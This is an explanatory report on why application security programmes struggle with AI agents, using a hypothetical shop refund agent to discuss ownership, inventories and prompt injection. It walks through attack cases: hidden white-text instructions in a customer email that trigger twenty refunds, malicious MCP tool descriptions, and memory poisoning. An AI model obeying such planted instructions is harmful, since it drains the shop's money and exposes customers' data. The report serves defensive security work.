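# Why application security programmes struggle to keep pace with agentic AI systems

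## What application security teams do and how AI agents differ from ordinary software

Application security, or AppSec, is the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in the software that an organisation builds and runs. An AppSec programme consists of the people, rules and tools devoted to this work. These programmes developed around code that engineers write, keep in a shared repository and release in versions. More recently, organisations have also begun to run AI agents, in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a function that sends email. An agentic AI system consists of one or more agents, together with their tools, data, credentials and surrounding code. Most of that code may be conventional, but much of the system's behaviour depends on the model and the text it receives, and the usual checks are less effective on these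 than on code.

### The AppSec cycle

AppSec teams look after far more software than they can examine closely. Black Duck (2026), a company that sells AppSec tools, assessed 111 organisations for BSIMM16, the sixteenth edition of its Building Security In Maturity Model. These organisations had about 91,200 applications in total, an average of roughly 820 each. With that many, a team first has to know which applications exist and which matter most. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, divides the job into 15 practices in its Software Assurance Maturity Model. For this first step, OWASP suggests asking five to ten questions about each application, such as whether it processes financial data or faces the internet. The team uses the answers to give the application a risk rating, and a mature programme keeps the ratings in a central inventory that it reviews periodically.

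*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, details the later steps, which follow the life of the software. The designers model the threats by working out who might attack the software, how they could get in, and what they could reach. Someone who had no part in the design then checks it. Once code exists, static analysis tools examine it for weaknesses without running it, and a person reviews the results. Other tools look for known vulnerabilities in the third-party packages that the software uses. This requires a list of the packages, which is called a software bill of materials, or SBOM, when it is machine-readable. Dynamic testing means running the software and observing what it does. It includes fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program malformed input, and, for high-risk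 software, penetration testing, in which a tester acts as an attacker.

This work often produces more findings than the developers can fix at once. The team ranks them by how easily an attacker could exploit each one and how much harm would follow, then decides whether to fix each flaw, work around it for now or accept the risk. After release, the team keeps watching for new vulnerability reports and problems in production, and uses what it learns in the next round of work.

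Application security teams deliberately do most of their work before release. Booth and colleagues endorse "shifting left", which means dealing with security as early as possible because early fixes cost less. That is good advice for software whose behaviour does not change after release.

### One email through the refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds up to £100 without approval, and replies by email. A customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived cracked and gives the order number.

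The email goes first to deterministic code, which gives the same result whenever its inputs and state are the same. This code assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives in one call. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions on refunds, a description of each available tool, and the customer's email. The model is a large neural network that continues a text one token, or word fragment, at a time. It can only output text, so it cannot query a database or move money itself. Here it outputs a request, in a fixed format, to run the order lookup with a given order number.

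The order lookup is a tool, a function or service that the agent can call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes retrieval tools, which fetch information, from execution tools, which act on the world. The lookup is a retrieval tool, and the refund is an execution tool. The lookup runs on an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The server uses a credential to get into the order database, which accepts this key or access token as proof of permission. The credential gives access to every order in the shop because the agent has to serve every customer.

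The order record comes back, the surrounding code adds it to the prompt, and the model runs again. This time it outputs a request to refund £38. The refund tool checks the amount against the £100 limit and passes it to the payment service. The model then runs once more to write the reply to the customer. Finally, the agent saves a note about the cracked kettle to its memory, which is the information it keeps between runs. The next time this customer writes, the note will go into the prompt too.

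The same survey defines agents as hybrid software systems that combine traditional components with AI models. In the refund agent's run, the model decides whether a cracked kettle deserves a refund, but traditional code enforces the £100 limit whatever the model outputs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) centres its architecture on a "runtime core", a layer of application logic that can prevent other components from directly accessing credentials and parts of the memory. In the refund agent, that layer is the only check on the model's output before the shop pays out money.

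### Prompt injection

The weak point in this run is the prompt, because the shop's instructions, the customer's email, the order record and any note from memory all reach the model as one stretch of text. This allows prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model. If the shop put its agent behind a chat window, a customer might type that the policy changed this morning and everyone now gets £100. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants text where the system will process it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. By this definition, a hostile email to the refund agent is indirect injection,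 even though its sender is a customer. So is a line that someone slips into a delivery note and the order lookup then adds to the prompt, in which case the person who wrote the email may be innocent.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that the text need not be visible to people, as long as the model processes it. Suppose the kettle email also contains, in white letters on a white background, a request to refund £100 on each of twenty old orders from the same account. A member of staff who opened it would see only the complaint about the kettle. If the model complies, each refund stays within the £100 limit, but the shop loses £2,000. The hidden text could also request customer data. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* warns that an attacker could trick a lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary, and the refund agent can also read and send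 such records.

Attackers already write such emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026) describes research by the email security company Barracuda. In one example, a hidden block in an invoice email told the AI assistant summarising it to add a fake priority action that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it analysed was, so the report is better evidence that attackers use the method than of how often it works.

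Web developers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. A language model enforces no such boundary inside a prompt. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix, and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares AI agents with human customer service agents, whom callers can also mislead, and similarly recommends limiting the damage that successful manipulation can do.

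David C also passes on a simple rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who emails the shop cannot issue refunds, so applying the rule strictly would mean removing the refund agent's refund tool while it processes the stranger's email. That would remove most of the reason for building the agent.

### How agents reach an organisation

How much of this an AppSec team sees depends on how the agent entered the organisation. Only one of the four common routes normally goes through the team's pipeline, the sequence of checks that code passes before release.

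An organisation's own engineers build one kind of agent on a framework, a code library that supplies the loop of calling the model and running its tools. The agent's code sits in a repository and gets the same review, scanning and testing as other code, although the scanners may treat the prompt as an ordinary text file.

The shop's head of customer service might instead build the refund agent on a low-code platform, picking tools from menus and writing the instructions in plain English. Help Net Security's *How AI agents are turning security inside-out*, an opinion piece from January 2026, points out that such an agent can act across finance and HR systems without ever passing through the development process. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes a test by the security company Zenity on a similar agent. Zenity built a replica of a customer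 service agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a low-code platform, connected it to a test copy of the customer database Salesforce, and attacked it until it returned whole records. Zenity sells protection for such agents and the data came from a sandbox, so the test demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

Agents also come built into products that companies buy. The shop's helpdesk supplier might add a refund agent to software the shop has used for years. The supplier may well have tested the agent, but the shop's AppSec team has no code to scan and must rely mainly on the supplier's documents. Booth and colleagues recommend writing security requirements into contracts and having suppliers attest that they meet them. This works better for a new purchase than for a feature added in an update long after the contract was signed.

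Developers' use of coding agents is a more confusing case because it only partly goes through the pipeline. A coding agent writes and runs code, often on a developer's own machine and with that developer's credentials. The security team's tools check the code it produces, but usually not the agent's instructions, the MCP servers it connects to, or what it can access while it works. The AI figures in BSIMM16 are mostly about the code. Black Duck reports a 12% increase in the use of risk ranking to decide where model-written code is safe to deploy, and a 10% increase in custom rules for automated code review that catch flaws specific to AI-generated code. An organisation could do both well without knowing which coding agents its developers run.

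### Four assumptions behind the usual practice

The cycle works as well as it does because, usually, an application has an owner, its parts can be listed, its code determines its behaviour, and it changes through deployments. None of these conditions held perfectly before agents, but the refund agent can break all four at once.

The first difficulty is ownership. Booth and colleagues suggest that each project have a designated code owner who reviews and approves every change others make. But the refund agent could be built on a low-code platform by a head of customer service who then leaves the company. The platform's administrators would be able to switch the agent off, but they would not know what refund rules it should follow. Finance would be accountable for the money but would never have seen the prompt. A tester who found that the agent pays out on forged photographs would have nobody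 to report it to, so the cycle would stop at the ranking and fixing stage.

Failures in the list of parts are harder to notice, because a team can produce an incomplete list and believe it complete. An ordinary SBOM for the refund agent would name the packages in the surrounding code but leave out the prompt, the contents of the memory and the fact that the lookup credential gives access to every order. Those matter more to an attacker than the version of the email library. The list of tools can also change. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* classes agents by whether they have no tools, known tools or arbitrary tools, and nobody can list the tools in advance for an agent with arbitrary ones. Even a correct entry can mislead. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in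 their tool descriptions. If the refund agent's order lookup tool came from such a server, the inventory would correctly list the tool but omit the hidden instructions.

Application security work often assumes that code fixes behaviour. If analysis of deterministic code shows that every refund follows an order lookup, that stays true until somebody changes the code. In the refund agent, the model's output determines the sequence of steps. Two customers may describe the same crack in different words, and one gets a refund while the other gets a request for a photograph. Even the same email may lead to different results on different days, because developers commonly set models to choose at random among likely continuations. This weakens a standard precaution. Booth and colleagues recommend adding a test for each reported vulnerability so that the error cannot return, but with an agent, a single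 pass shows only that the attack failed that time. Static analysis can still check the £100 limit, which is ordinary code, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the model will generate twenty refund requests.

Everything that a team does before release assumes that software changes only when someone deploys a new version. Booth and colleagues advise testing each release thoroughly, rolling it out in stages and keeping a way back to the last good version. But a manager can edit the refund agent's prompt in a web console, the model's supplier can replace it with a newer one, and whoever runs the MCP server can add a tool, all without a deployment. Help Net Security argued that a small change to a prompt can alter what an agent does as much as a code change can, and this seems right. For example, deleting the sentence that tells the agent to look up the order first gives the shop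 a new refund process.

Memory is even more unusual, because it changes during normal work. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and succeeds in planting false entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. If a hostile email left a note in the refund agent's memory that a certain customer needs no order check, going back to last week's release would restore the old code but would not remove the note.

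How badly the assumptions fail depends largely on how an organisation gets its agent. Engineers who build their own can name an owner, keep the prompt in the repository and treat each edit to it as a release, which restores a fair part of what the cycle needs. Customers using someone else's agent mostly cannot do this. Only the third assumption fails in every case, because a model always chooses the steps. Current guidance keeps the cycle but extends it. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, from November 2026, covers identity, access and runtime protection as well as architecture, supply chain and testing.

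### Reading the survey figures

Much of the evidence on how many organisations run agents, and how well they control them, comes from surveys. Vendors fund many of these surveys and sell remedies for the problems reported. Respondents describe their own practices and are seldom a random sample. BSIMM16 is more careful than most because security professionals interview each organisation, but the 111 organisations assessed may not be representative of others. Black Duck's announcement also gives percentage increases without their starting points, so a 10% increase could mean a rise from 20 organisations to 22. Comparing surveys with different wording is also unreliable. If one asks whether a company "uses" AI agents and a later one asks whether it has "deployed" them, the wording alone could account for the difference in results.

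## Deciding who is responsible for each agent

A security finding is useful only if somebody has the knowledge and authority to act on it. For an ordinary application, the engineering team that wrote the code can usually explain the flaw, fix it and release a new version. Several teams often share the work on an agent, and none of them controls enough of it to do all three alone.

Suppose the online shop's head of customer service asks for the refund agent because refunds take up much of her staff's day. The shop's engineers write the prompt and the surrounding code. An identity team, which manages accounts and access across the company, issues the credential for the order database, and an outside supplier provides the model. Shortly before launch, somebody sends AppSec a form to request approval for the agent.

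Everyone can do their own job properly and still leave important decisions unmade. The identity team checks that the request for database access is genuine, but it doesn't know whether the agent needs every order or only those from the last 60 days. The engineers could work that out, but nobody asks them to. The head of customer service chose the £100 limit with kettles in mind and never considered an email that requests twenty refunds at once. When the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, nobody is responsible for retesting the agent. AppSec can report that prompt injection remains possible, but it has no authority to decide that the shop can afford the losses. If AppSec approves the form anyway, the others may reasonably assume that it has accepted those losses.

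The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first issued in January 2026, recommends dividing the duties by team. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for and what data the agents can reach. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses by modelling threats and attacking the agents. This division is sensible, but it doesn't specify who should make the hardest decision, which is whether the risk left after these precautions is tolerable. IMDA says only that "organisations" should decide, which in the shop's case could mean any of four departments.

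### Who answers for AI agents today

In surveys about who is in charge of AI security, the most common answer is the security department, though often fewer than half of respondents choose it. The *AI Security Decisions Report*, published in September 2026 by security practitioners Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, draws on answers from over 300 security professionals. The chief information security officer (CISO) or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the respondents' organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

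The true share of unsettled organisations may well be higher. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose job included securing AI to take the anonymous survey and asked them to pass it on to a peer who "owns AI security". Companies where nobody has that job were therefore less likely to hear about it.

Responsibility looks more scattered for agents in particular. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, which collected 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. The Alliance asked who decides how agents log in to systems and what they can reach. Security teams led these decisions at 28% of organisations, development or engineering at 21%, IT at 19% and identity teams at 9%, while another 9% had no clear owner. Aembit, which sells access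 management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

Asked who takes responsibility after an agent does something unintended, 28% of the same respondents named security or IT teams, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% did not know. Business owners do not appear in the reported figures on access. Some of them may therefore be answering for mistakes by agents whose access they had no say in, although these totals cannot show how often that happens within a single company.

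Security had a much larger role in an earlier survey. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), security teams led the protection of AI systems at 53% of organisations. Google funded the survey, which drew 300 responses in summer 2025. Its question was about protecting AI in general rather than agents' access, so the drop from 53% to 28% is not a trend. The more interesting result is that dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups all took part in decisions to deploy AI, according to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*. Security teams were therefore often protecting systems that others had chosen to deploy.

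Accountability for AI governance also varies with company size. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 CISOs by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter. At companies with revenue below $1 billion, the CISO held primary accountability in 26% of cases, more than any other executive. At companies between $1 billion and $10 billion, the CISO's share fell to 11%, and the chief information officer led with 38%. Above $10 billion, the CISO's share was 7%, and a chief AI officer or head of AI led with 22%, against 18% for the chief information officer. Only 73 CISOs answered for these largest companies, so the AI officer's lead over the chief information officer amounts to about three people. At every size, between 15% and 19% of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable.

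All of these figures are about departments or executives, but a tester with a finding about the refund agent needs to reach a specific person. Gravitee (2026), which sells agent management software, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK in October 2026. Fewer than one in ten of their organisations had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. Of the respondents, 58% had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, and only 25% held a named person responsible afterwards. If that 25% refers to the organisations that had such an incident, it is about 14% of the whole sample. That is more than the share with a formally accountable person, so some organisations seem to have identified who was responsible only after something had gone wrong.

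So a smaller share of organisations can say who is responsible for a particular agent than for AI in general. Differences in wording and sponsorship probably explain part of this, but companies may also appoint a head of AI long before anyone goes through their agents one by one.

### Central security ownership

The simplest arrangement is to make the CISO accountable for every agent. Employees then know whom to call, and one team can apply the same rules to agents from engineering, finance and customer service. Security staff are also the most likely to know about prompt injection. In a small company this may be the only realistic choice, since nobody else has the expertise.

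Making the CISO responsible is a weak arrangement because the CISO controls few of the things that determine the outcome. The security team doesn't know whether a photograph of a cracked kettle is adequate proof of damage, or how many customers a stricter rule would anger. The CISO also has an incentive to refuse the agent, because they get the blame if it pays out on fraudulent claims and no credit if it saves customer service 200 hours a month. The head of customer service has the opposite incentive, because she gets the savings and somebody else answers for the losses.

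There is some evidence that this mismatch is already common. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* draws on a 2026 survey by the internet infrastructure company Fastly. At 73% of organisations the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach, but IT operations took part in managing incidents at 69% and cybersecurity teams at 64%. Respondents split evenly, 43% to 43%, on whether ownership was clear. The questions covered breaches of all kinds, so agents did not create the problem, but they probably make it worse because a single agent can connect systems that belong to several departments. Similarly, in an IBM study of 2,000 technology executives, described in IT-Online's *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for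 AI systems they did not fully control.

Security teams also make their own mistakes with agents. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, Vintz, whose company sells security software, says a security team set up a misconfigured agent that let thousands of employees pull up financial models, strategy documents and internal messages they had no right to see. This is one vendor's anecdote about an unnamed company, but it is a fair reminder that when security both builds and approves an agent, nobody independent checks the work.

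### A business owner for outcomes and security for the limits

In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. The CISO should be responsible for the guardrails, which cover what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly somebody can stop it. He says the vendor is "never the answer", because regulators and courts hold the organisation that switched on the agent accountable for what it does.

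Under this arrangement, whoever benefits from the agent is also responsible for its losses. If the head of customer service answers for fraudulent refunds, she has a reason to ask whether the agent needs to pay out £100 without approval, or whether £40 would cover most claims. The arrangement also fits the direction of financial regulation. Nandakumara says the UK's senior managers regime and APRA, the Australian financial regulator, both expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes.

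Responsibility for outcomes is hard to separate from responsibility for guardrails. The £100 limit is part of the shop's refund policy, and it is also the main control on how much an attacker can steal. If the head of customer service wants to raise it to £250 before Christmas and the CISO objects, dividing responsibility this way doesn't settle who decides. A business owner can also accept a risk that falls largely on other people. The refund agent can read every order, so a successful attack might expose customers' addresses, and the cost would not appear in the customer service budget. An owner who doesn't understand prompt injection may also approve whatever the engineers propose.

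Nandakumara's rule for enforcing the arrangement is that an agent without a nameable owner should not be in production. This is easy to apply to new agents, but applying it to existing ones could mean switching off something that customers rely on because its builder changed jobs. He suggests that organisations with agents already running start with the agent that can access data they cannot risk losing, which seems more practical.

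### An owner for each cell of the AI Defense Matrix

Zeltser and Yu, in *AI Defense Matrix*, assign ownership by task. Their grid has eight rows for kinds of AI asset, such as models, training data and agent identities. Its six columns are the functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used US standard: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each of the 48 cells covers defensive activity. For example, the cell for responding to problems with agent identities includes revoking credentials, quarantining the agent and ending its sessions. Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, recommends starting with the govern column, which deals with ownership, policy and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The organisation then assigns an owner to each of the cells that matter most to it.

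The grid helps expose work that everybody thought somebody else was doing. For example, it has a cell for detecting tampering with an agent's memory, a job few companies would think to assign unprompted. Zeltser and Yu also merged two kinds of asset into one row wherever the same team defends both with the same tools, so a row will often match an existing team. This matters because their survey also found that respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for the three assets that make agents work: the software connecting the model to its tools, the data flowing through the agent, and the agent's identity.

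But the matrix assigns responsibility by kind of asset, and an agent is made of several kinds. The refund agent's prompt belongs to the row for orchestration tools, its emails and memory to runtime data, its database credential to agent identities, its model to the model row and its MCP connection to gateways. A company could fill in all 30 cells in those five rows and still have nobody who answers for the refund agent as a whole. None of the matrix's 48 cells covers deciding whether a shop should let software hand out refunds in the first place. Zeltser warns that distributed ownership can turn "everyone's responsibility" into no one's, and the matrix leaves that risk open.

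The second arrangement looks like the best basis for most companies. Each agent has a business owner, security sets the limits, and a senior executive settles disputes between the owner and security. The matrix can then be used to check that the supporting work across the company has owners too. Deloitte takes a compatible view, that no single function can manage AI risk from end to end, but that sharing that work should not make it unclear who is accountable.

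### The refund agent's responsibility table

A short table can record the result for each agent. The shop's might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's purpose | Head of customer service | A written statement of which refunds the agent may handle |
| Grant access | Manager of the order database, within limits that security sets; the identity team issues the credential | The engineers' list of the data the agent needs |
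| Accept the remaining risk | Head of customer service, up to £5,000 of expected losses a month; finance director above that | AppSec's estimate of what an attacker could take |
| Pay for fixes | Head of customer service | A budget and an agreed claim on the engineers' time |
| Switch the agent off | Any on-call engineer or security analyst; the head of customer service decides when to restart it | A switch that works, and permission to use it without asking |

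Suppose an AppSec tester shows that one email with hidden text can extract twenty refunds of £100. AppSec expects about three such emails a month, or £6,000 in monthly losses. This exceeds the limit for the head of customer service, so the decision goes to the finance director, who refuses to accept the risk. The engineers propose a daily cap on refunds to any one account. The work takes two days, and customer service pays for it. Without the table, the finding might have sat in a queue while AppSec asked engineering to fix it and engineering asked who had requested the change.

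The last row matters most outside office hours. An analyst who sees forty refunds go out in ten minutes should be able to shut the agent down without first finding the head of customer service, because a needless shutdown only delays some replies. Restarting the agent exposes the shop to the same attack again, so that decision belongs to the person responsible for the losses.

A limit in pounds does not cover the risk of a data leak, so the shop's privacy lead should also agree to the agent's access to customer records. Neither customer service nor finance can sensibly accept that risk on behalf of the customers.

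Who is responsible depends on where the agent comes from. If the head of customer service builds the agent herself on a low-code platform, the platform's administrator can switch it off and needs to know that he is allowed to. If the agent is part of the helpdesk supplier's product, the shop may be able to switch it off only through a control that the supplier provides. IMDA recommends settling the supplier's obligations in the contract and checking that the product offers narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. Where these are missing, the shop can build its own alternative or give the agent less to do, for instance by letting it draft refunds for a person to approve. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 version of the guidance added best practices and case studies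 on third-party agents, among other subjects.

Agents that call other agents need one more line, naming who is responsible for the decision to trust those agents. The shop's refund agent might ask a courier company's agent whether a parcel was damaged in transit, and pay out on a false confirmation. The shop can hold its head of customer service responsible for trusting the courier's agent, even though it cannot hold the courier's staff responsible for its refunds. In Gravitee's survey, 97% of respondents ran agents that call other agents, and 40% connected to agents belonging to other organisations, but only 27% defined who was accountable across the chain.

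### Signs that ownership has failed

An agent can have a listed owner but nobody actually responsible for it. This probably happens most often when the owner leaves or changes jobs and the agent keeps running. A company can catch this by checking its list of owners against its staff records each month, and can help prevent it by making the handover of agents part of leaving, like returning a laptop.

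An owner who cannot stop the agent is harder to spot. The test is to ask the owner to have it switched off at an agreed time and see how long that takes. This may show that the only person with access to the platform is on holiday, or that stopping the agent also stops the email system. The owner should also be able to say, without looking it up, what the agent is for and what data it can reach, which someone listed as the owner of 150 agents probably can't do.

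Other signs appear in AppSec's records. Findings that pass back and forth between teams, or stay open because the owner has no budget, suggest that the named owner lacks authority. If AppSec signs most of the decisions to accept a risk, the business is leaving those decisions to a team that was meant to advise it. A shared mailbox in the owner column usually means that the organisation has put off choosing an owner. The organisation can also ask an engineer, a security analyst and a customer service manager separately who would decide to restart the refund agent after an incident. If they give three different names, the responsibilities in the table have not been put into practice.

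### Whether naming an owner improves security

Most of the advice above assumes that an agent with an owner is safer than one without. The best direct evidence comes from Zeltser and Yu's survey, but it is limited. Respondents whose organisations had not settled accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. However, only one respondent in eight, or roughly 40 people, was in the unsettled group. If, for illustration, 10% of the comparison group had no such controls, twice that rate would be eight people out of 40, and a few different answers would change the ratio considerably.

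Even a solid link would not show that naming an owner leads to controls. Companies that have used AI for longer or have larger security budgets are more likely to have both. Zeltser similarly suggests that many of the unsettled organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. If so, naming an owner would change little unless the company also made that decision. The survey also counted controls, some of which may not work.

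In Gravitee's survey, however, financial services firms had the strongest controls but the least clarity about ownership, with 44% calling accountability unclear. They also reported the most incidents, at 66% against 52% overall. This doesn't prove that ownership is useless, because banks may notice more incidents through closer monitoring or may attract more attackers. But it does show that an industry can build strong controls without first settling who owns its agents.

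IANS asked 113 CISOs how confident they were about managing AI risk over the next 24 months. *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow*, an analysis of the results by the consultancy Okoone, finds that the pessimistic CISOs reported weaker governance ownership. Okoone rightly distinguishes this confidence from independently observed security outcomes. The IBM study found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that build controls directly into their AI systems than at those that rely on manual governance, but this finding concerns controls rather than who is responsible for agents, and IBM sells such controls.

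None of these surveys compares the same organisation before and after it named owners. A company with a few hundred agents could test the effect fairly easily by assigning owners in half of its departments six months before the rest and measuring how long findings wait for a decision. For now, the case for naming owners is that the AppSec cycle needs somebody to decide what happens to each finding. Having an owner won't stop the refund agent's model from reading hidden text in an email, but the owner can shorten the time that the agent goes on paying out after a tester reports the flaw.

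## Finding the agents and listing their parts

A company can only assign an owner to an agent it knows about. AppSec teams mostly learn about software from code repositories, releases that pass through the pipeline, and an audit once or twice a year in which managers report what their departments use. This works fairly well for software that takes months to build and needs an engineer to release it, but someone who isn't an engineer can build an agent in an afternoon.

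### How agents escape the usual lists

Lists of code repositories miss most of the ways agents enter an organisation. They leave out agents on low-code platforms and in purchased products. For a coding agent, they show only the code it has written, and its settings often stay on a developer's laptop.

Audits find only the agents that exist at the time and that a manager thinks to mention. An agent deployed in February may run until an audit the following January before anybody asks about it. Even then, a manager who thinks of it as "the refunds automation" may leave it off a form about AI.

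An agent on the list can also gain new abilities without anyone releasing new code. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how this works in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, the two first agree on which features they support. Before the agent can call any tools, the software must request a list of them, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. If the operator of the shop's order server adds a tool that exports all orders to a file, the refund agent may receive it the next time it connects, although nothing in the shop's repository has changed.

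Some designers want this behaviour. In *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system of agents that runs physics simulations, the prompts contain no fixed tool names. A new tool in the registry becomes available automatically to any agent whose prompt permits it. This is convenient for maintainers, but a list of tools taken from the code would be empty.

### How often organisations find unknown agents

Surveys suggest that unknown agents are common but can't show how many remain undiscovered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. The Alliance announced this as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents, which is a slightly different claim because the respondents had already found the agents they reported.

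In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been confident despite recently finding agents they hadn't known about. Their confidence can be reasonable. A company that found nothing may not have looked, while one that searches thoroughly will find more agents and has better grounds for confidence.

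The word "visibility" may also be too broad. Help Net Security reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The Alliance's respondents most often named internal automation and scripts (51%) as places where unknown agents appeared. Language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins, came next at 47%, while 40% named software services with built-in automation and 40% named workflows that developers had created. The high figure for scripts is mildly encouraging, because an AppSec team can search for scripts if developers keep them in a repository.

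A separate Alliance survey covers unsanctioned agents, which people use without the organisation's approval. These agents may still be widely known. Everybody in customer service might use the refund agent daily even though nobody approved it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) draws on 445 responses from September and November 2025, 54% of which reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to be much use, since it groups a company with one unsanctioned agent with a company that has ninety.

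In the same survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, given by 34%, was that between 26% and 50% of their agents had one. The true share of agents with an owner is probably lower, because respondents are unlikely to have counted agents they didn't know about.

Token Security paid for the survey of 418 people and Zenity for the survey of 445. Both companies sell products that discover agents, and both helped write the questions. The figures are reasonable evidence that many organisations have incomplete lists, but weak evidence of how incomplete any particular list is.

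### Five places to look

No single source covers every kind of agent, so a team has to combine several. Code is the easiest place to start, because AppSec can already search it. An agent that uses a framework has to import it, so searching for the import lines will find the agent. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,399 agent projects from GitHub this way. They searched for five frameworks, then discarded projects where they could not recognise any agent components. A company should do the same check, because developers often leave behind imports from abandoned experiments.

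A search for frameworks misses agents whose code calls a model directly, so the team should also search for the model suppliers' own packages. Neither search shows whether the code is running or finds agents on low-code platforms or in purchased products.

MCP configuration files show which servers an agent can connect to. They are stored in repositories and on developers' laptops, where device management software can often collect them. Drako's *Agent BOM* documentation describes a scanner that reads source code and these files without running anything. The scanner in AgentBOM's *Minimal bill of materials generator for AI agents* also lists the names of secrets that an agent's code refers to, without reading their values. A secret named "payments key" is a good hint that the agent can move money.

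However, the configuration file usually names only the server, not the tools it supplies. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to know what authority a server presents to the agent as well as which package is installed. The team therefore has to connect to each server, request its tool list and save a copy for later comparison. It should use an isolated machine to connect to any server that nobody recognises. Configuration files also miss tools that developers write directly into an agent's code.

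Low-code and cloud platforms are the best place to find agents that business staff have built. An administrator can often export a list of a platform's agents, with their creators and connections. This is harder when an organisation uses many platforms. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), the full report of the Zenity survey, found that only 5% of organisations used a single agent platform, while 43% used four or more. The team should also include business software with built-in agents, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce and ServiceNow (IT Brief Australia). An export will omit accounts that employees opened with personal email addresses, and it may include dozens of drafts that never ran.

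The team can use credentials to work backwards from the data to the agents. It asks the manager of the order database for every account and key that can read orders, then finds out what uses each one. This can reveal an agent however it was built, even if it runs on a supplier's servers. The method fails when an agent has no credential of its own. Docker sells software for running applications, and its paper *Agent Baseline* describes most current agents as using an existing person's login, so that other systems record their actions as that person's. If the refund agent used the head of customer service's account, the database manager would see only that the head of customer service was looking up an unusually large number of orders.

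Network logs can fill part of that gap. An agent on a company laptop or server has to contact its model, and the log shows the connection to the model supplier even when encryption hides the content. It is hard to tell from the log whether an agent or an employee using a chatbot made the connection, although connections every ten minutes throughout the night strongly suggest an agent. This method also misses agents that run entirely in a supplier's cloud and agents whose model runs on the same machine.

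The team then has to merge the results, because one agent may turn up under several names. The refund agent could be a project in the code search, a service account in the database and an unexplained connection in the network log. Matching these records by credential and machine keeps the shop from counting one agent as three, and fills in much of the agent's inventory entry.

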